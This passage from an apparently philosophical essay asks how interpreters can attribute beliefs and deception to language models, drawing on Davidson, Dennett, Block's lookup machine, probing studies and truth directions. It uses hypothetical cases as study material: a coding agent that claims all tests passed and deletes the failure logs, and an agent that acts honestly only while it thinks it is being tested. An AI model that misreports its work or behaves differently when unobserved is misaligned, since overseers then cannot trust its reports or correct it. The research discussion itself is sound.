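Moreover, failing to try harder is evidence against a desire only if the model believes that trying harder would help. A human translator may also care which charity gets the prize money and still translate every text equally well. Desires can easily explain the other results, too. The models work harder when told to and do worse work for a harmful cause, as we would expect if they wanted to follow instructions and avoid contributing to harm. The experiment therefore seems to be good evidence that the rankings don't motivate effort, but weak evidence that the models want nothing.

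The rankings may influence models' choices more than their effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

### When a false statement is a deception

To call a statement a deception, an interpreter has to attribute a belief, a desire and an intention together. Smith and colleagues define *strategic deception* as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. The coding agent's report meets this definition if the agent believes that two tests failed, wants the user to accept the work, and tries to make the user believe that all the tests passed by saying so.

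Much misleading behaviour requires less than this. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner will believe, whereas a poker player who bluffs is trying to change what an opponent thinks. Smith and colleagues suggest watching how the dog responds when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it has probably learned a habit. If the coding agent says "All the tests passed" at the end of every job, even to a user who is reading the failures on the screen, it probably isn't trying to deceive anyone.

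Lies, in the sense of statements that the speaker believes to be false, are simpler to look for because the interpreter doesn't have to attribute an intention to mislead. The interpreter still has to identify the belief, and three of Smith and colleagues' cases show how difficult this can be.

In an example from MASK, a test of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent at a secure facility that has been breached. The president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and described its posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label the answer dishonest. But when Smith and colleagues showed Gemini such prompts and asked who had probably written them, it often named an AI safety researcher. When asked to stop role-playing, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini again. So Gemini was probably writing fiction and didn't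 expect to fool the reader.

Smith and colleagues also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it, though strong evidence could change its answer. When they told it only to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect was much weaker. They conclude that the original instruction may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it was mistaken, not lying, when it said it was Qwen.

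In the third case, a user asks for a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses and says that the right answer will help them make a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. It seems to have wanted both to refuse and to follow the formatting instruction. A competent deceiver wouldn't have revealed the trick, but Gemma may have intended to deceive and failed to suppress its habit of explaining itself.

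A model's written reasoning sometimes makes its intention fairly clear, as when the coding agent writes "I'll say the tests passed so that the user doesn't check". Smith and colleagues think that reading this reasoning is a sound way to label deception in current models, which rarely manage a complicated plan without writing it out. But a model that writes no such sentence may still be dishonest, and future models may be able to plan a deception without writing anything down.

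Actions are useful evidence because they can conflict with what a system says. If a coding agent reports success, then deletes the log of the failures but no other logs, it has behaved as though it knew about the failures and wanted to hide them. An interpreter should still check whether the agent routinely deletes logs of that kind.

Even this method can fail, because a deceptive agent that recognised the test could report the failures in every copy the interpreter made of the conversation. It would then behave exactly like an honest agent until it judged that nobody was testing it.

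## Check the internal mechanism as well as the behaviour

If a deceptive agent can behave like an honest one in every test, an interpreter has reason to look at what produces an agent's behaviour. Researchers can record every number a language model computes and change any of them. Philosophers disagree about how much what researchers find this way should affect the beliefs we attribute to the model.

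### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that can converse sensibly about anything for an hour. Its programmers first list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party's replies all make sense. To give the machine a definite personality, they might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine then works like this:

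1. The user types a sentence.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and outputs its second sentence.
3. The user types another sentence.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and outputs its fourth, and so on.

Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it outputs a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius until we learn that he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. On his view, Martians with a psychology very different from ours could still be intelligent, as long as they didn't work like the lookup machine.

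Block was writing about intelligence, but the machine is also a problem for interpretivism about belief. If the programmers thought Sydney was Australia's capital, the machine would say so, place the parliament there and defend its answer when challenged. An interpreter would attribute a false belief to the machine, although only the programmers seem to have one.

Interpretivists can reply by accepting that the machine has beliefs, as Michael Dummett's view suggests. In a passage Block quotes, Dummett says a robot with the right behaviour would understand a language as much as we do, whatever its internal mechanism. Interpretivists can also deny that the machine's behaviour is good enough. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

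Interpretationists can instead add a condition that excludes the machine. On Dennett's view, attributing beliefs to the machine must explain its behaviour better than its design does, but the lookup procedure already explains every reply. Davidson could add that the machine has never had any dealings with Australia. Both conditions exclude the machine, but the first depends on its mechanism and the second on its history. Block regards any condition on internal processing as a concession to his view.

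Another objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about the concept of intelligence.

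But the size of the table matters a lot when we interpret a real system. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights occupies about 10^12 bits, too few to hold anything like Block's list. It could still have memorised particular answers, such as the textbook answer to an optical illusion. Looking inside the model can help show which answers it works out and which it only retrieves.

### Why Davidson thought the program was not enough

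Davidson didn't expect knowledge of a machine's workings to reveal what it thinks. In "Representation and Interpretation" (1990), he imagines a builder who copies a person molecule by molecule. The builder may know everything about the copy's physics and biology and still have no idea what it is thinking.

Davidson thinks that physical science may be able to describe each mental event without having any general terms that pick out beliefs or desires. He compares this to counting sheep and goats after forgetting the words "sheep" and "goat". You could still correctly list the sheep as animals 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12, but the list wouldn't let you classify animal 13 or state the general truth that goats have horns.

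Davidson's main reason is the principle of coherence. An interpreter can identify beliefs only by finding them largely rational, whereas physicists don't have to find quarks rational to identify them. He concludes that the only way to tell whether a device has beliefs is to interpret its behaviour as we interpret a person's. He accepts that physical facts can roughly explain thought, as when a drug affects someone's attention.

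### Computational interpretation and thought logs

Chalmers is more optimistic. His computational interpreter can use facts about a network's surroundings as well as its workings. This answers part of Davidson's complaint, because the interpreter doesn't have to work out from the weights alone which city "Canberra" refers to.

The interpreter also needs principles that connect these facts with attitudes. Chalmers finds two kinds in existing theories. *Information* principles hold that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, so a state that is active whenever there is a cat may represent cats. *Use* principles hold that a state represents whatever it leads the system to deal with. If strengthening the state makes the system talk about cats or look for them, that is also evidence that the state represents cats. Information principles work well for perception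 but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use principles often leave several interpretations open. Chalmers reports that theories increasingly combine the two.

His long-term goal is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A log could also show whether the coding agent that wrongly reported success was mistaken or deceptive. The final action would be the same either way, but the beliefs and goals listed before it would differ.

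A complete log of a system's attitudes may be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Mars is red, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments or the most important attitudes, and perhaps adding the system's reasons for them.

No current method comes close. Researchers can edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises tourists to fly there, but the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Another method, the *sparse autoencoder*, breaks activations down into millions of features, but many of these correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than propositions. Models also write out their reasoning in sentences, but these are often incomplete or inaccurate, so they don't make a reliable log.

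### The Othello network

Most attempts to find beliefs inside a model use a *probe*, a small, separate classifier that predicts something about the model's input from the model's activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a well-known example by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a language model on lists of moves in Othello, a game played with black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The model received only moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules or description of the board, but it learned to output legal moves with high probability. The game has far too many positions for the model to have memorised them all.

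Li and colleagues then trained probes to determine from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The activations therefore contained information about the whole board, although the model had been trained only on moves.

The simplest kind of probe, a *linear* probe, multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a layer has two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, and a probe for "the disc on e4 is black" multiplies them by 2 and −1. The total is 2.5, which the standard formula 1/(1 + e^−total) converts into a probability of 0.92.

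This shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers perform an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes to match. In the example, changing the activations to −0.5 and 1.5 makes the total −2.5 and lowers the probability that the disc is black to 0.08. When researchers changed the Othello network's activations in this way to represent a white disc on e4 instead of a black one, its moves became more appropriate to a board with a white disc there. Chalmers takes this as stronger evidence that the network has an attitude about the state of the board.

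Probing results also depend on which labels the researchers choose. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that describing the Othello board as "mine" and "yours" gives very different results from describing it as black and white. A disc that stays black belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next. A researcher who tried only one set of labels could miss how the network represents the board.

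The type of probe also matters, because a simple probe may miss information that a model's activations contain. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether probes could use DeepSeek-R1's activations to predict its final answers to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, while an *attention probe*, which can combine information from different positions in the text, was right 88%.

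A more powerful probe might be computing the answer itself. To check for this, the researchers trained the same attention probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This check is weaker than it looks, because random labels contain no pattern to learn, so a probe trained on them would fail on new questions even if it were powerful enough to solve the original task.

### Four conditions on an internal belief

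Finding information about a board or a city inside a model doesn't show that the model believes anything. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state tracks the truth on matters the model should know about | Probe the model on settled facts, such as the capitals of countries |
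| Coherence | The state respects logic and doesn't depend on wording | Compare sentences with their negations, paraphrases and combinations |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works for different subjects | Train a probe on cities and test it on numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Alter the state and see whether the output changes to match |

The accuracy requirement applies Davidson's principle of charity to the model's internal representations. A researcher should start with facts that the model almost certainly knows, just as an interpreter starts with beliefs about whether it is raining rather than beliefs about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only *reasonable* beliefs, which would be closer to Lewis's version of charity. They rejected this because it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a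 model trained on much of the internet.

A researcher can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. If a probe assigns a probability of 0.7 to "even" and 0.6 to "odd", the state it has found is incoherent.

Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but an interpreter would then find it very hard to identify the model's beliefs about a new subject.

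They illustrate use with a model advising someone who wants to stay dry in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers pushed the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that it uses the state as a belief. In general, though, use is hard to test because a belief's effect depends on what the system is trying to do, and true beliefs help with lying as well as with speaking honestly.

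None of these conditions is enough alone. Researchers have to train probes on uncontroversial facts, and nearly all such facts are also widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe could therefore be detecting popularity instead of truth. Implanting false facts in a model can help distinguish these possibilities. If the model has come to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, a probe for its beliefs should classify that claim as true, whereas a probe for popular opinion should not.

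Herrmann and Levinstein turned to internal states partly because they thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. Models couldn't receive payment for a bet, for example, and didn't make long-term plans. This reason is weaker now, because agents that edit files and carry out long tasks provide much more behaviour to interpret.

### The dispute over truth directions

The most disputed candidate for a belief-like state is a *truth direction*, a direction in the model's activation space that separates statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false. A persona vector is also a direction in activation space, but it represents a character trait.

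Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that identified true statements with high accuracy, but their statements included no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues used a different method, which looked for coherent states and didn't need labels for true and false, but it also turned out to be fragile.

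Bürger and colleagues offer an explanation. They found two directions instead of one. A *general* direction tracks truth, while a *polarity-sensitive* direction also depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. A simplified example, with made-up scores, shows why this would cause trouble:

| Statement | General | Polarity-sensitive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is Australia's capital (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
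| Sydney is Australia's capital (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Sydney is not Australia's capital (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Canberra is not Australia's capital (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on sentences like those in the top two rows can separate them by either score or by their sum. If it learns the sum, it can't separate the bottom two rows. A probe that has learned the general direction gets all four right. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues' classifier identified clear truths and falsehoods with 94% accuracy from the activations in layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

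Other results are mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that sufficiently large models represent truth in a clear linear structure, and that interventions can make a model treat a true statement as false or the reverse. But in some cases, the direction representing truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Friedman and Duede cite later work by Bao and colleagues (2025) as evidence that many of the early problems can be overcome, but see no consensus that models have beliefs.

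Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) test the four conditions most directly in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth and that changing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. The directions were consistent across subjects when the researchers trained the probes on varied data. The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another.

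These findings make it hard to maintain that truth probes detect only superficial features of affirmative sentences. But even if shifting a model's activations along a truth direction changes its behaviour, that isn't conclusive evidence that the model uses the direction to represent truth. If the model only has to label statements "true" or "false", the intervention might make it more likely to output "true" without changing what it believes about the world. It would be better evidence if the intervention changed the model's travel plans or its advice about umbrellas.

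A statement can also fail to be true because it is incoherent rather than false. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) tested whether a model's activations distinguish coherent statements from incoherent ones. Classifiers that used only surface features, such as words and letter sequences, were close to chance, while a probe of the middle layers did significantly better. The study used only 85 prompts, but it suggests that researchers should include incoherent statements when they test a truth probe. Otherwise they might confuse a model's response to a false claim with its response to an incoherent one.

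### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that even a perfect truth probe might not identify beliefs. They draw on Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for a purpose. A lawyer who doubts her client's honesty may accept that he is honest when she plans his defence, but not when he asks to borrow money from her.

Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same in different contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. But acceptance, like belief, can influence a model's output, occur across many topics and be fairly coherent. Friedman and Duede argue that many internal states will therefore fit both descriptions, and that current probes are too coarse to tell belief from acceptance.

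Suppose a user asks an agent to draft a holiday budget and gives the price of a flight as $400. The agent uses that figure throughout. It may believe that the flight costs $400 or only accept it for the exercise. The interpreter can vary two things:

- The stakes: the user now wants the agent to buy the ticket, which is not refundable. An agent that had only accepted the price should check it first. One that firmly believed it has less reason to.
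- The evidence: the agent finds an airline notice that gives the price as $650, but the user still wants a budget based on the original figure. The agent can go on accepting $400 for the budget, but it should no longer believe that this is the price.

Friedman and Duede want to put such tests first. They recommend varying a model's training and standing instructions, its prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it retains. They support this with research on weakly electric fish, which change their electrical signals when they meet to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. When they watched fish hunting, they learned that such broad signals come mainly from other fish trying to communicate, while signals from prey are narrow. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would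 otherwise have missed.

The objection is convincing against a probe used in only one context. But the fish story ends with the discovery of a mechanism, and an interpreter can use a probe in every context that Friedman and Duede recommend. In the budget example, a probe might classify "The flight costs $400" as false while the agent goes on using the figure. That would be evidence that the agent accepts the figure, because people can accept things without representing them as true.

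The same behaviour can also fit several attributions, as it did with the robot that brought the blue mug. Block reviews a more extreme case, in which Hilary Putnam imagined people who are in pain but never show it, and perfect pretenders who act as if they are in pain when they aren't.

Changing the situation will usually show which attribution is right, but Friedman and Duede acknowledge that this may not work with a system that recognises tests. The system's internal states may then be the only available evidence of what it would do when nobody is testing it.

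### What to conclude when the inside and the outside disagree

Suppose an assistant consistently names Canberra as Australia's capital, but a truth probe classifies "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. An interpreter shouldn't immediately conclude that the assistant is lying.

Even an accurate probe can produce many false alarms. Imagine that 20 of an assistant's 1,000 statements are insincere, and that a probe correctly classifies 94% of both the sincere and the insincere ones. It will flag about 19 of the 20 insincere statements, but also about 59 of the 980 sincere ones. Only about a quarter of the flagged statements will then be insincere. The interpreter should therefore:

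1. Check the probe on negations, paraphrases and related facts about capitals.
2. Intervene on the state that the probe has found, and see whether the assistant's answers and plans change as a belief about the capital would lead us to expect.
3. Look for behaviour that fits the internal state in new situations, especially ones in which the assistant has no reason to suspect a test.

If the conflict remains, the conclusion depends on what a belief is. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, attributes to Davidson and Dennett something like the claim that there is no gap between our best judgments of a subject's beliefs and the truth about them. On that view, if attributing the belief that Canberra is the capital still makes the best sense of everything the assistant does and would do, then the assistant has that belief, and the internal state must be something else. But if the probe leads the interpreter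 to find that the assistant books flights to Sydney whenever nobody seems to be watching, the earlier interpretation was based on too little behaviour and should change.

A representationalist judges what the assistant believes by its internal state, provided that the state plays the role of a belief. If altering the state changes the assistant's bookings and its other reasoning about the capital, the assistant believes that Sydney is the capital, and its answer "Canberra" needs another explanation, such as deception or an instruction. If altering the state changes nothing, the state is not a belief and the probe is no reason to doubt the answer.

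| Finding | Interpretivism | Representationalism |
|---|---|---|
| All behaviour fits a belief, but no probe finds a matching state | Attribute the belief | Suspend judgment, since the probes may be too simple |
| A probe finds a contrary state that the system doesn't use | Keep the attribution based on behaviour | Disregard that state |
| A contrary state guides some of the system's behaviour | Reinterpret all the behaviour together | Attribute the contrary belief and explain the conflicting answers |
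| All behaviour fits a belief, but the system only looks up stored replies | Attribute the belief, unless the theory adds a condition on mechanism or history | Deny the belief |

In practice, the two views will often lead to the same conclusion once the interpreter has run enough tests, because a state that plays the role of a belief should affect behaviour somewhere. They differ most clearly over Block's machine, because no further conversation with it would reveal that it only looks up its replies.
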